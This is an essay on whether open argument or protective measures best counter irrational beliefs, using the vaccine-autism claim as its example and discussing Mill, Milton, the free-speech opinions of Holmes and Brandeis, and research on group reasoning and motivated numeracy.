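# Can rational argument correct irrational beliefs, or do societies need protection against them?

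## What the question asks

Many people hold beliefs more firmly than their evidence warrants, and philosophers have long disagreed about the remedy. Some think that an open exchange of reasons and evidence will correct such beliefs. Others think that certain beliefs spread too fast, or are too hard to change by argument, and that a society must also limit their reach. The dispute belongs partly to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and partly to political philosophy, because the ways to limit a belief's reach range from school lessons to prison sentences.

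A familiar example is the belief that childhood vaccines cause autism. In November 2025 a World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism, as it had in 2002, 2004 and 2012 (UN News, *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*, 2025). Yet in a May 2026 poll by KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, 36% of parents thought it probably or definitely true that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had been proven to cause autism (KFF, 2026).

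The philosopher Shaffer (2019), in *Explaining Evidence Denial as Motivated Pragmatically Rational Epistemic Irrationality*, describes an imaginary believer called Jane Novax, who is generally sensible. She knows that no good study supports her view and that many reputable ones contradict it, but she dismisses these as fakes that help drug companies sell their products. She cares a great deal about her place among like-minded people.

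Suppose Jane has a son who is due for his MMR vaccine. Her brother can argue with her, or he can refuse to bring his newborn to the house until the boy is vaccinated. Her doctor can go through the studies with her, or can simply announce that it is time for the shot. A government can publish the evidence, keep unvaccinated children out of school, require websites to label the claim as false, or fine people who spread it.

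A government could also be on either side. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to state that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism, according to a Good Morning America comparison of the old and new wording. On its page *Autism and Vaccines*, the agency now says the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, because studies have not ruled out the possibility that they do. The CDC revised its statement in July 2026 but kept that position, according to Funk (2026) in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*.

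### Irrational beliefs and false ones

An irrational belief is one that a person holds more firmly than her evidence supports, or keeps regardless of the evidence. It need not be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) mentions the delusion that one's spouse is unfaithful, which may be true. A husband who is certain of it because of the pattern of lights in the street is irrational even if his wife is having an affair. A false belief can also be rational. If a clinic puts another child's record in a boy's file, his mother may wrongly believe that he has had his second dose, but she has good evidence for the belief and one phone call would correct it.

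The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. By Bayes' theorem, the odds a person should give the claim after seeing the evidence are her earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If Jane is 80% sure that vaccines cause autism, her odds are 4 to 1. A large study then finds no link, a result ten times as probable if vaccines do not cause autism as if they do. The likelihood ratio for her claim is 1/10, so her odds should fall to 0.4 to 1, which is a confidence of about 29%.

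But Jane expects drug companies to fake such results. On that assumption, the study would have come out the same way whether or not vaccines cause autism, so the ratio is 1 and she stays at 80%. Her belief is self-sealing, meaning that she treats evidence against it as something it predicts. Her arithmetic is correct, but she lacks evidence for the cover-up.

### Error, conspiracy, ideology and delusion

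Most people who are wrong about vaccines are not like Jane. KFF (2026) found in its autumn poll that about half of US parents think spacing vaccines out is healthier for children. Many of them have probably never heard a reason to think otherwise. That is ordinary error, and it is irrational only if people are more confident in it than they have grounds to be. On the best-known vaccine myths, KFF found that fewer than one adult in ten chose "definitely true", while at least half chose "probably true" or "probably false". In *Strategies for Improving Vaccine Communication and Uptake*, a 2024 report for the American Academy of Pediatrics, O'Leary, Opel and colleagues estimated that 1% to 3% of parents refuse all vaccines and judged most hesitant parents to be ambivalent.

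A conspiracy belief explains events by a secret plot, and often explains the evidence against it the same way. Some conspiracies are real, so a person who believes in one is not necessarily irrational. The belief becomes irrational when the person would count nothing as evidence against it.

An ideological conviction is a belief someone holds because of what it does for her. It is part of the outlook of her party, church or movement, and she would lose friends and standing if she gave it up. Psychologists use the term identity-protective cognition for assessing evidence in a way that protects one's place in a group that shares the belief. Shaffer argues that this can be rational in a practical sense, because the belief brings companionship, but irrational as a judgement about vaccines. *Autism Misinformation Remains Prevalent* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports a survey of 30,288 US adults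 by Perlis and colleagues, in which strong Republicans were almost four times as likely as strong Democrats to think that childhood vaccines raise the risk of autism. The gap is consistent with Shaffer's account but does not prove it, because Republicans and Democrats also hear different things from the people they trust.

Clinical delusion is a symptom of illness. One patient in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry insisted that she had died two weeks earlier and asked whether the hospital was heaven. Nobody proposes public debate as a treatment for such a belief, so delusion lies at the edge of this dispute. The boundary is less clear than this case suggests. The DSM-5, psychiatrists' standard manual, describes delusions as fixed beliefs that do not yield to conflicting evidence, which fits Jane rather well. But its glossary exempts beliefs that a person's culture or subculture ordinarily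 accepts, and that exemption covers Jane's. The manual also acknowledges, in a passage quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that a delusion can be hard to tell from a strongly held idea. *What Makes a Belief Delusional?*, by Bortolotti, Gunn and Sullivan-Bissett, distinguishes definitions based on poor evidence from definitions based on harm to the person's functioning.

The same sentence, "vaccines cause autism", can express any of these states, and Jane's belief is both conspiratorial and ideological.

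### Argument and other kinds of influence

Rational argument is an attempt to change a belief by offering reasons and evidence that the listener can assess. Pressure, reward, framing and restricted access to information change beliefs in other ways. Jane's belief is worth keeping because of the group membership that comes with it, so Shaffer recommends pressuring her by pointing out, or creating, social disadvantages of holding it. Such disadvantages give Jane a reason to want to drop the belief but no reason to think it false.

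Framing can influence a decision more subtly. A doctor can ask a parent, "How do you feel about vaccines today?" or can speak as if it is settled that the child will be vaccinated. MDedge reports that the second, "presumptive" format is associated with higher uptake, though the parent learns nothing new about autism. The American Academy of Pediatrics, quoted by TechTarget, advises against using defaults indiscriminately and finds them easiest to justify when the benefit is high and the risk is certain to be low.

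Real conversations mix argument with social influence. The philosopher Dutilh Novaes argues in *Can arguments change minds?* that people weigh an argument only after its source has caught their attention and earned some trust. One of her cases is Derek Black, raised as an heir to the American white-supremacist movement, who gave up his views after a year or two of arguing over statistics with fellow students at Shabbat dinners. Most of the campus had ostracised him by then. He credits the arguments, at least in part. Dutilh Novaes grants that in such cases a wish to belong may have changed the person's mind, and that the person may not be able to tell whether it did.

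The definition is harder to apply to a fact that is true but selectively chosen. In April 2026, the CDC's autism page cited a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines. The agency acknowledged that the study reported no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders, but then picked out of the supplementary material a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome for each extra milligram of aluminium, among children born between 2007 and 2018. Even if the figure is accurate, a parent can assess it only if she knows how many conditions and birth years the researchers examined, because at the usual threshold about one comparison in twenty looks significant by chance when there is no real effect.

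The definition suggests asking whether the fact would still persuade a listener who knew what the speaker had left out. If it would, it is a short argument; otherwise it works by restricting access, whatever its form. This test also applies to health campaigns. A leaflet that gives the death rate from measles but omits the risk of fever seizures after MMR probably passes, since the seizures are rare and seldom do lasting harm. The leaflet would still be better if it mentioned them.

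### What counts as a correction

A correction is a change of belief towards what the evidence supports. It can be partial or complete, temporary or permanent. If the jealous husband becomes less certain, that counts as a correction, even though he was right about his wife. The backfire effect occurs when an attempt to correct a false belief strengthens it.

Correcting a belief may not change behaviour. O'Leary and colleagues separate attitudes (thinking vaccines safe), intentions (being willing to vaccinate) and behaviour (the child gets the vaccine). In KFF's figures, belief and behaviour are only loosely related. Among parents who had skipped or delayed recommended vaccines, 57% thought the MMR claim probably or definitely true, so some four in ten did not endorse it. Among parents whose children were up to date, 30% thought the same but had vaccinated anyway. A doctor could therefore correct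 a parent's belief without getting the child vaccinated, or the reverse.

Experimenters usually ask people to rate a claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Suppose a group of believers averages 80 before a conversation with a doctor and 64 after it. Part of that 16-point fall may have other causes. People picked for high scores tend to score a little lower the next time anyway, and some guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly. The researchers therefore assign other believers at random to a control group, who talk for just as long about something else. If the control group's average falls by 3 points, the conversation accounts for the remaining 13.

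To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide this difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. With a standard deviation of 26, a difference of 13 points is a standardised effect size of 0.5. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.5 means that about 69% of the people who had the conversation score below the control group's average. But an average fall of 13 points could mean that everyone fell by 13, or that one person in five fell by 65 and the others did not change.

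### From teaching to legal penalties

A protective intervention limits the spread or influence of a belief by means other than arguing with the people who hold it. These interventions range from mild to severe.

| Measure | Applied to the vaccine claim | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Schools show pupils how researchers test whether a vaccine is safe | Read, say and share anything |
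| Warning | A clinic tells new parents about the claim, and what is wrong with it, before they meet it | The same |
| Label | A website attaches a notice to posts that make the claim | Read and share the post, with the notice |
| Reduced circulation | The website shows those posts to fewer people | Find the post by looking for it |
| Removal | The website deletes the posts or closes the accounts | Make the claim elsewhere |
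| Legal penalty | The state fines or imprisons people who make the claim | Make it only by breaking the law |

Researchers call the second measure prebunking, which means warning people about a false claim or a misleading technique before they come across it. The ladder ranks measures by how much they take away from speakers and their audience, not by how well they work. It also leaves out who is acting, which can matter as much, since a deletion by one website among many is milder than the same deletion ordered by a government. Measures that don't restrict speech are not on the ladder. For example, requiring children to have their MMR vaccine before starting school limits how Jane's belief can affect other families without limiting what she can say.

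Epistemic paternalism is interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, to improve their beliefs. Restricting what people can read for this purpose is one example. A restriction meant only to protect third parties, such as infants too young to be vaccinated, needs a different defence.

### Three separate questions

The question contains three separate questions. The first is whether an individual, such as Jane or someone less committed, changes her mind when she hears good reasons. The second is whether open debate corrects a whole public over time, a tendency known as self-correction. The third is whether anyone is justified in intervening. People often argue as though an answer to one settled the others.

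Argument might work well on individuals while the public's beliefs get worse. If doctors persuade a thousand parents a month to give up the vaccine belief and online videos persuade twelve hundred to adopt it, the belief spreads even though persuasion works in both cases. Dutilh Novaes points out that bad arguments also change minds, given attention and trust. For persuasion to correct the public's beliefs, something more is needed, such as a truth advantage, meaning that argument is better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones. Even then, the good arguments have to reach people. The public's beliefs can also improve when argument fails with individuals, since a belief can die out without anyone changing their mind if the young never adopt it.

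Societies may need protection against irrational beliefs even where argument eventually corrects them. John Stuart Mill thought that wrong opinions gradually yield to fact and argument, but "gradually" may be too slow. In the measles outbreak that began in New York City in 2018, 85% of the patients were unvaccinated and, O'Leary and colleagues report, 81% were 18 or younger. Parents' mistaken beliefs about vaccines can harm their children before argument corrects them. Argument also takes up the time of the people who make it. In 2010 more than half of the paediatricians in one survey were spending 10 to 19 minutes counselling a parent about vaccines, often several times a day.

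The failure of debate does not show that protection is justified. Karl Popper thought a tolerant society could suppress intolerant movements as a last resort, but he considered suppression unwise while argument and public opinion could keep them in check. Labels and bans may not work on people whom argument failed to persuade, and some may object that bans violate rights even when they work. Whoever has the power to label or remove claims may also be wrong. CBS News reported in *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* that in August 2026 President Trump, who has publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism, ordered a reduction in the shots recommended for American children. A law allowing officials to suppress vaccine misinformation would have let his administration decide what counted as misinformation.

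## The case that free discussion is enough

People who trust open debate to deal with irrational beliefs rely on an argument that goes back at least to the seventeenth century. Its parts come from different authors, but they fit together like this:

1. People can generally tell better arguments from worse ones.
2. Free discussion exposes them to the arguments on both sides.
3. True claims have better arguments behind them than false claims do.
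4. So free discussion moves people towards the truth.
5. A society cannot trust any censor to do better.

The conclusion is that a society should leave irrational beliefs to discussion. Step 4 gives the direction of change but not how long it takes, so Jane Novax might give up her belief about vaccines this year or in thirty years. Premise 5 does not depend on the others, because censorship could be worse than debate even if debate corrected very little. This premise is a strong reason against bans and removals, where someone decides what others may hear, but a very weak one against teaching pupils how vaccine trials work.

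### Why truth should win an open contest

The poet John Milton, in *Areopagitica* (1644), attacked an order of the English Parliament that required official approval before a book could be printed. He imagined Truth and Falsehood wrestling, and asked "who ever knew Truth put to the worse" in a free and open encounter. He also thought readers were able to tell them apart. He cited Dionysius of Alexandria, a third-century churchman who worried about reading heretical books until a vision told him to read whatever he liked, since he could examine it for himself.

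Milton's confidence was partly religious, since he held that truth is strong "next to the Almighty". His own examples are less encouraging. He says that the theologian Arminius was led into error by an anonymous tract he had picked up to refute. He also says that a new truth often looks less plausible at first than many errors, because prejudice and custom cloud people's judgment. He meant this as a reason not to let licensers ban books, but ordinary readers have the same prejudices.

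John Stuart Mill gave a secular explanation of how discussion corrects error in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a question at all unless the answer is self-evident. If most opinions are still sensible, it is because people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. Experience alone is not enough, he argued, because people need discussion to work out what most facts mean.

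This is in tension with premise 1, because if ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge, it is unclear why hearing both sides would help them. Mill gives part of his answer near the end of the chapter. He concedes that free discussion often makes sects more extreme, because people reject a truth more violently when an opponent proclaims it, but he thinks it benefits the "calmer and more disinterested bystander". So Jane need not change her mind when her brother argues with her. It is enough if a cousin who hears them both sides with the better argument. There are many potential bystanders on this subject, since few of the adults KFF polled were certain of the vaccine myths.

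Mill set a high standard for premise 2. He thought people should hear an opposing view from someone who believes it and will defend it in earnest, because a teacher who disagrees with it will present it badly. But Dutilh Novaes objects that Mill paid more attention to censorship than to whether anyone listens. Premise 2 can fail even without censorship, because people can avoid those who disagree with them and the views of marginalised groups attract less attention.

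### Why a censor would do no better

Milton argued that licensers could do their job only if they were infallible and incorruptible. He also thought the job impossible, because ideas spread through talk, songs and foreign books as well as through the presses that Parliament controlled. He compared licensing to shutting a park gate to keep the crows in.

Mill centred the case on human fallibility. He said that anyone who silences an opinion because he is sure it is false assumes that his own certainty is the same as absolute certainty. He considered the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, and so may ban opinions on the same basis. Mill replied that relying on an opinion because nobody has refuted it, despite every opportunity, is different from assuming it is true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it.

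I think of a health ministry as the natural test of this reply.

A ministry can run a vaccination programme on the assumption that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism, because researchers are free to look for a link and have repeatedly failed to find one. If the ministry banned that research, it would lose its grounds for confidence. This argument is weaker against narrower measures, such as a website deleting posts about vaccines, because researchers can still publish and the evidence stays open to challenge.

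Mill used the example of the emperor Marcus Aurelius to argue that even a wise and well-meaning ruler can be wrong to censor. Mill considered him gentle, just and wiser than anyone else of his time, yet he persecuted the Christians because he sincerely believed that their religion would dissolve society. A modern censor would have to claim better judgement than his. Banning opinions for being harmful instead of false does not solve the problem, because people can also dispute whether an opinion is harmful.

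The argument entered American constitutional law through Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in a 1919 case. According to the National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States*, the defendants were Russian immigrants sentenced to twenty years for leaflets attacking American intervention in Russia. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. Holmes granted that persecution is "perfectly logical" for people who have no doubts. But he argued that time has overturned many beliefs that people held confidently, and that the best test of an idea is whether it can win acceptance against its rivals, as goods do in a market. The phrase "marketplace of ideas" comes from this comparison.

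Holmes claimed less than Milton had. He called competition between ideas the best test of truth, but the best test available may still be a poor one, and he called the constitutional theory behind it "an experiment". His dissent supports premise 5 more than step 4. His comparison with a market also suggests a difficulty, because markets supply what buyers want, and Jane wants a belief that lets her keep her friends.

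### What discussion does for beliefs that are already true

Mill gives four grounds for free discussion. The first is that a silenced opinion may be true, and the second is that a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth. He thought Rousseau's eighteenth-century opponents, who admired civilisation, were nearer the truth than Rousseau, but that Rousseau saw drawbacks of civilisation they had missed. Similarly, some critics of vaccines are wrong to say that vaccines cause autism, but MMR does occasionally cause fever seizures, and a broad ban on criticising vaccines could suppress that fact along with the error.

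Mill's other two grounds apply even when the accepted opinion is entirely true. The third is that if nobody contests the opinion, people hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. The fourth is that they gradually forget what it means, so it no longer affects how they live. Mill called such a belief a "dead dogma". His main example was the Christians of his day, who agreed that the poor are blessed but took their standards of conduct from their neighbours.

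These grounds show that protection could do harm later, not that discussion corrects anyone. Mill thought that beliefs held without understanding tend to collapse at the first appearance of an argument. A mother who has her children vaccinated because everyone does, and who has never heard the case against it, may have no answer when she meets a confident opponent online. Mill based this claim on his impression of Victorian society, but psychologists can test it. Where real opponents have disappeared, he wanted teachers to stand in for them and put the difficulties to their pupils just as forcefully.

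### When truth loses, or wins too late

The defenders of free discussion did not think truth always wins. Mill called the idea that it always triumphs over persecution a "pleasant falsehood". By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and each time the authorities put it down. He thought truth's real advantage is that people keep rediscovering it, until it reappears at a time when nobody can crush it.

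Mill conceded that enough legal or social punishment will generally stop an opinion from spreading, whether it is true or false. So he could not argue that bans on false beliefs are bound to fail, and he had to rest his case against censorship on the fallibility of the people who impose it.

Milton set narrower limits on toleration. He refused to tolerate Catholicism, which he considered a threat to all other religions and to civil government. He opposed requiring approval before a book was printed, but he accepted that the authorities might burn a harmful book afterward.

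Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that discussion is "ordinarily" adequate protection against harmful doctrines. The National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California* describes the 1927 case in which he wrote this, that of Anita Whitney, whom California had convicted for helping to organise a branch of the Communist Party. If there is time to expose a falsehood, Brandeis argued, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". He thought repression was justified only in an emergency, and only if the threatened harm was serious. A state could not, for example, make it a felony to join a society that defends walking across other people's wasteland, even if a trespass were about to happen. Brandeis nevertheless voted to uphold Whitney's conviction, because she had not argued at trial that there was no serious and immediate danger, and there was evidence of a conspiracy to commit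 serious crimes.

The vaccine case falls between Brandeis's categories. There is always time for another debate about whether vaccines cause autism, but an unvaccinated child may catch measles while the debate goes on. His test is whether there is an opportunity for full discussion before the harm occurs, which is easier to satisfy than a test of whether discussion will have changed enough minds by then. He and Holmes were also writing about punishment by the state, so their opinions do not settle whether a website may label a post or a school may require vaccination.

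### Argument as an asymmetric weapon

In 2017 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended debate in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He was answering *The Problem With Facts*, an article in which the economist and journalist Tim Harford concluded from the Brexit vote and the rise of Donald Trump that facts seem "toothless". Harford hoped that engaging stories and documentaries might make people more curious about science.

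Alexander's main objection is that documentaries work equally well for both sides. A health agency can film a smoker who is dying of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos. He calls documentaries, violence and emotional rhetoric "symmetric weapons". He calls reasoned debate an "asymmetric weapon" because people who are right can produce better evidence, which gives them an advantage. A side that relies on documentaries wins only if it happens to have better film-makers.

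On this view, argument can be enough even if it favours the truth only slightly. If the side that is right has a 52% chance of winning each debate, and the debates are independent, it will win a majority in about 62% of runs of a hundred debates and about 89% of runs of a thousand. Independence matters because people who copy one another's opinions can repeat the same mistake a thousand times. If argument slightly favoured the side that is wrong, that side's advantage would grow in the same way. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* cites a warning from the writer Davis Kingsley that some methods do favour the wrong side. Lying may be one of them, since inventing a claim is quicker than refuting it.

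Alexander also replies that Harford used facts to persuade his readers that facts do not persuade. He adds that other researchers had looked for the backfire effect, on which Harford relied, and had not found it. Alexander admits that his replies are a little unfair, and the first of these works only against the claim that facts never persuade anyone. Harford could say that facts persuade attentive readers and few other people. But Alexander also argues that anyone who thinks logic fails on half the population needs some reason to believe that he is in the other half, and would have to use logic to find it.

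Alexander claims this asymmetry only for ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he says these may never occur. Even a minimally productive debate, in his view, has five requirements. Two people who disagree must be talking to each other, and both must have chosen to be there. Each must respect the other and accept that he may be the one who is wrong. There should be no audience keeping score, and they should stick to one agreed question. He thinks people rarely meet these requirements, and so have little ground for saying that debate has failed.

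That is a fair reply to anyone who treats a shouting match at a rally as proof that logic cannot persuade the other side. It also narrows the case for free discussion, because most public argument about vaccines does not meet the five conditions either, and removing censorship does not create them.

Alexander's evidence is anecdotal. He quotes seven favourable comments from Trump supporters on his 2016 case against voting for Trump. Several found it the best argument they had read for the other side, but none said they had switched. He believes a series of such arguments might have changed their minds. He also mentions two readers leaning towards Hillary Clinton who felt uncomfortably close to being convinced by the replies in favour of Trump. This is evidence that argument can move people in either direction, but an asymmetric weapon has to favour the truth. Alexander describes debate as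 slow, difficult to extend to large numbers and useful only with people who argue in good faith. He hopes these people include a disproportionate number of scientists, writers and community leaders, who can influence others.

### Reasoning in groups

The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), proposed a reason to expect ordinary people to be good at judging arguments, which would make Premise 1 more plausible. They argued that the function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others produce. Humans depend on what they tell one another and are easily misinformed, so they benefit from checking a speaker's reasons before believing him. Psychologists had generally assumed that reasoning exists to help individuals reach better beliefs and decisions, which makes it puzzling that people reason so badly alone.

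On this theory, speakers normally argue one side, as barristers do, and listeners check their arguments. Reasoning should therefore work better in a group whose members disagree than in one person's head. In a comment on the theory, *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, Evans (2011) replied that even if reasoning evolved for argument, humans came to use it for reflection and for weighing decisions. Premise 1 does not depend on who is right, because it concerns how well people judge arguments now.

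The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side? The answer is E and 7, since an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, but nothing on the back of that card could break the rule.

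In 1998 the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this kind of puzzle to individuals and to small groups who could discuss it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), put the success rates at 10% to 20% for individuals and 70% to 80% after discussion. Later experiments found smaller gains. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (2024) cites a rise from 9% to 50% in one and from 20% to 63% in another.

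Groups should do somewhat better than individuals simply because they are more likely to include someone who knows the answer. If one person in ten can solve the puzzle alone, about 41% of groups of five will contain at least one solver. That person still has to convince the others, so a group success rate of 70% would mean that many groups found the answer when no member had started with it.

Groups might also just follow their most confident member. Trouche and colleagues tested this without group discussion. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems, including this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The answer is 5 cents. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. After answering, each student read a short printed argument from an earlier participant,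 without being told who that person was or how sure they had felt. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched to it 45% of the time, and no student with a right answer switched to a wrong one.

In further experiments with adults and with ten-year-olds, a group member who had the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. But the researchers had deliberately chosen problems on which argument was most likely to matter. They also describe an earlier, less encouraging study in which pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs in which the more confident partner was right adopted the right answer, but seven of the 12 pairs in which the more confident partner was wrong adopted the wrong answer.

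Puzzles with provable answers are a favourable case for argument because one person can demonstrate the answer to another using rules they both already accept. Mill noticed this about mathematics, where he said all the argument is on one side. Dutilh Novaes points out that people more often face questions of value and judgement, where there is no conclusive evidence that argument reliably leads to better answers.

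Vaccine safety is different again. It is a factual question with a right answer, but Jane's brother cannot demonstrate that answer in conversation. With the cards, he can show her in a minute why she has to turn over the 7, and she would lose nothing by being wrong. To show her that vaccines do not cause autism, he has to rely on studies that neither of them carried out and that she thinks are fake.

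For less tidy problems, *Thinking together* (2026) lists studies in which group discussion improved lie detection, medical diagnosis and forecasts of political and economic events. These tasks are closer to ordinary life, though participants usually have no reason to prefer one answer to another. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* notes that most research on group reasoning has studied people from rich Western countries.

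### Which premises are empirical

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. The puzzle experiments support premise 1 for questions with provable answers but don't settle it for other questions. Premise 2 will hold in some places but not others, depending on what people read and whom they talk to.

Premise 3 is harder to classify, because a "better" argument could be one that the evidence supports more strongly or one that more people find convincing. If "better" means better supported, premise 3 is close to a fact about probability. Suppose that a vaccine is harmless and that each study of it has a 5% chance of finding a link by chance. About two out of forty studies will find one, so the evidence as a whole will almost certainly favour the truth, even if a campaigner quotes only those two. But premise 1 then has to mean that listeners can recognise which side the evidence supports, which is a substantial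 claim about psychology. If "better" means more convincing, premise 1 is trivial and premise 3 becomes the substantial claim. Either way, the argument depends on a truth advantage, which experimenters can look for by having people argue for both true and false claims.

Step 4 follows for a single listener who hears both sides and judges them well. Whether it holds for a whole public also depends on who talks to whom. Researchers study this with mathematical models.

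Premise 5 is partly empirical, since historians can compare the record of censors with that of open debate. But Mill also held that the best government has no more right to silence an opinion than the worst, and evidence of successful censorship could not refute that claim. Experiments also cannot settle how many cases of measles a society should accept while it waits for argument to work.

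## Why a good argument can leave a person unmoved

The case for free discussion assumes that people who hear both sides can generally tell which has the better arguments. Jane Novax has heard both sides about vaccines and has not changed her mind. Psychologists and philosophers offer three rival explanations for why people like her don't. She may be protecting her place among her friends, she may be trusting the wrong people, or she may have learned to ignore arguments she cannot judge. Which explanation is right matters in practice, because another study will not move someone who is afraid of losing her friends but might move someone who only distrusted the researchers behind the last one.

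### Attention, trust and content

Dutilh Novaes says an argument goes through three stages. First, it has to get the listener's attention, for which many other things compete. Second, the listener has to decide that the source is worth her time, which depends on whether she thinks it competent and well disposed towards her. Third, she weighs what the argument says, and she may still misunderstand it, reject it, or find it sound and refuse to change her mind. Many people who refuse vaccines stop at the second stage. They distrust the drug industry's motives, a suspicion Dutilh Novaes considers "not entirely unreasonable", so they never weigh the data.

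One of her examples of a person persuaded by argument is Megan Phelps-Roper, whose grandfather founded the Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas congregation that pickets funerals with anti-gay signs. Phelps-Roper went to ordinary public schools, so she had heard opposing views since childhood, but from people whose opinion she did not value. In 2009 she joined Twitter to spread the church's message and began arguing with users including David Abitbol, a web designer in Jerusalem. The exchanges were fierce, but she came to like some of her opponents and to care what they thought of her. Several knew the Bible well, and the arguments revealed inconsistencies in the church's teaching. She left the church in November 2012, although it meant losing contact with most of her family.

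This is one woman's account of her own conversion, and she already had doubts about the church's predictions of the end of the world. The three stages also show only where an argument fails. They don't explain why Jane, who knows what the studies found, gives those findings no weight.

### Reasoning to protect one's place in a group

The best-known answer comes from the legal scholar Dan Kahan. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue that being mistaken about climate change does an individual American almost no harm, because her own vote and shopping have no measurable effect on the climate. But if she disagrees with her friends about it, she may lose their trust. So it makes sense for her individually to read the evidence in whatever way keeps her in good standing with them, even though everyone suffers when everyone does this. Kahan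 and colleagues think very few topics work this way; Americans do not divide by party, for example, over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

This theory of identity-protective cognition makes a surprising prediction. If people use their intelligence to defend their side, the best reasoners should disagree most. To test it, the researchers gave 1,111 US adults a short test of numeracy, which is skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully, and then a single problem. Some participants read about a trial of a cream for skin rashes, with these results:

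| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The table is easy to misread, as Yu and Opfer (2024) explain in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*. Readers tend to notice the 223 recoveries, which outnumber both the 75 failures beside them and the 107 recoveries below. But 84% of the untreated patients got better and only 75% of the treated ones, so the patients who used the cream did worse. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the patients who used the cream did better. The remaining participants saw the numbers presented as results from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with crime going down or up instead of rashes getting better or worse.

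Overall, 59% of people chose the wrong answer. On the skin cream question, numerate people did better and politics made no difference. On the handgun question, highly numerate people whose politics fitted the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics it contradicted. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points.

According to Kahan and colleagues, people stop thinking when they reach an answer they like. The quick answer in this experiment is always wrong. People who like it accept it, whatever their ability, while people who dislike it look harder, and the numerate ones find the mistake. If that is right, better education in science and statistics would widen political disagreements. But the 20-point difference between the two gaps has a margin of error of 16 points either way. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone who read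 the table correctly changed their mind about guns.

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the numeracy effect. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists ten earlier attempts, of which one found the effect, six did not and three had mixed results. Kahan and his co-authors had suggested that the failures came from small and unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, which one of the original authors had agreed beforehand was good enough. They tested five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. Numerate people read the table more accurately, by the same margin whether or not they would welcome the answer.

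Stagnaro and colleagues did find that people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their political side. Even this smaller effect does not appear in every study. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, which put questions about masks, lockdowns and vaccines to 1,114 people, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well whichever conclusion the data supported.

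Yu and Opfer also drew the numbers as coloured lengths along a line. Accuracy was 75% higher than with the table, and the drawing helped whether or not people liked the result. Much of what looks like stubbornness in these experiments may therefore be trouble with fractions. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to argue with the public, because redrawing a chart is easier than changing what listeners' friends think.

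### Different starting beliefs

In *Science Communication, Cultural Cognition and the Pull of Epistemic Paternalism*, the philosopher Davies argues that differences in background beliefs can explain the remaining political gap as well as a wish to belong can. He gives the example of someone who sees a couple quarrelling in the street, looks away, hears a smash, and looks back to find the woman dead among broken glass. The witness concludes that the man killed her. A person who knew that drinkers upstairs had lined up whisky bottles on the windowsill would not be so sure, yet both are reasoning well from what they know.

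Kahan's experimenters can randomly assign the evidence people see, but not their politics. Conservatives and liberals arrive with different beliefs, and these could produce the results without any loyalty to a group. Even the pattern in the handgun experiment could arise this way, because it is reasonable to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. Someone who sincerely believes that gun bans cut crime has good reason to look twice at a table that seems to show the opposite.

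Kahan replies that it would be a wild coincidence if people's beliefs about guns, the climate and other unrelated matters lined up with their politics for innocent reasons. Davies answers that nobody can call it a coincidence without first working out what rational people would believe in the same circumstances. He cites a mathematical model by Weatherall and O'Connor in which people trust those who already agree with them on other subjects. The people in the model split into two camps that disagree about several unrelated questions, although none of them cares about belonging to either camp.

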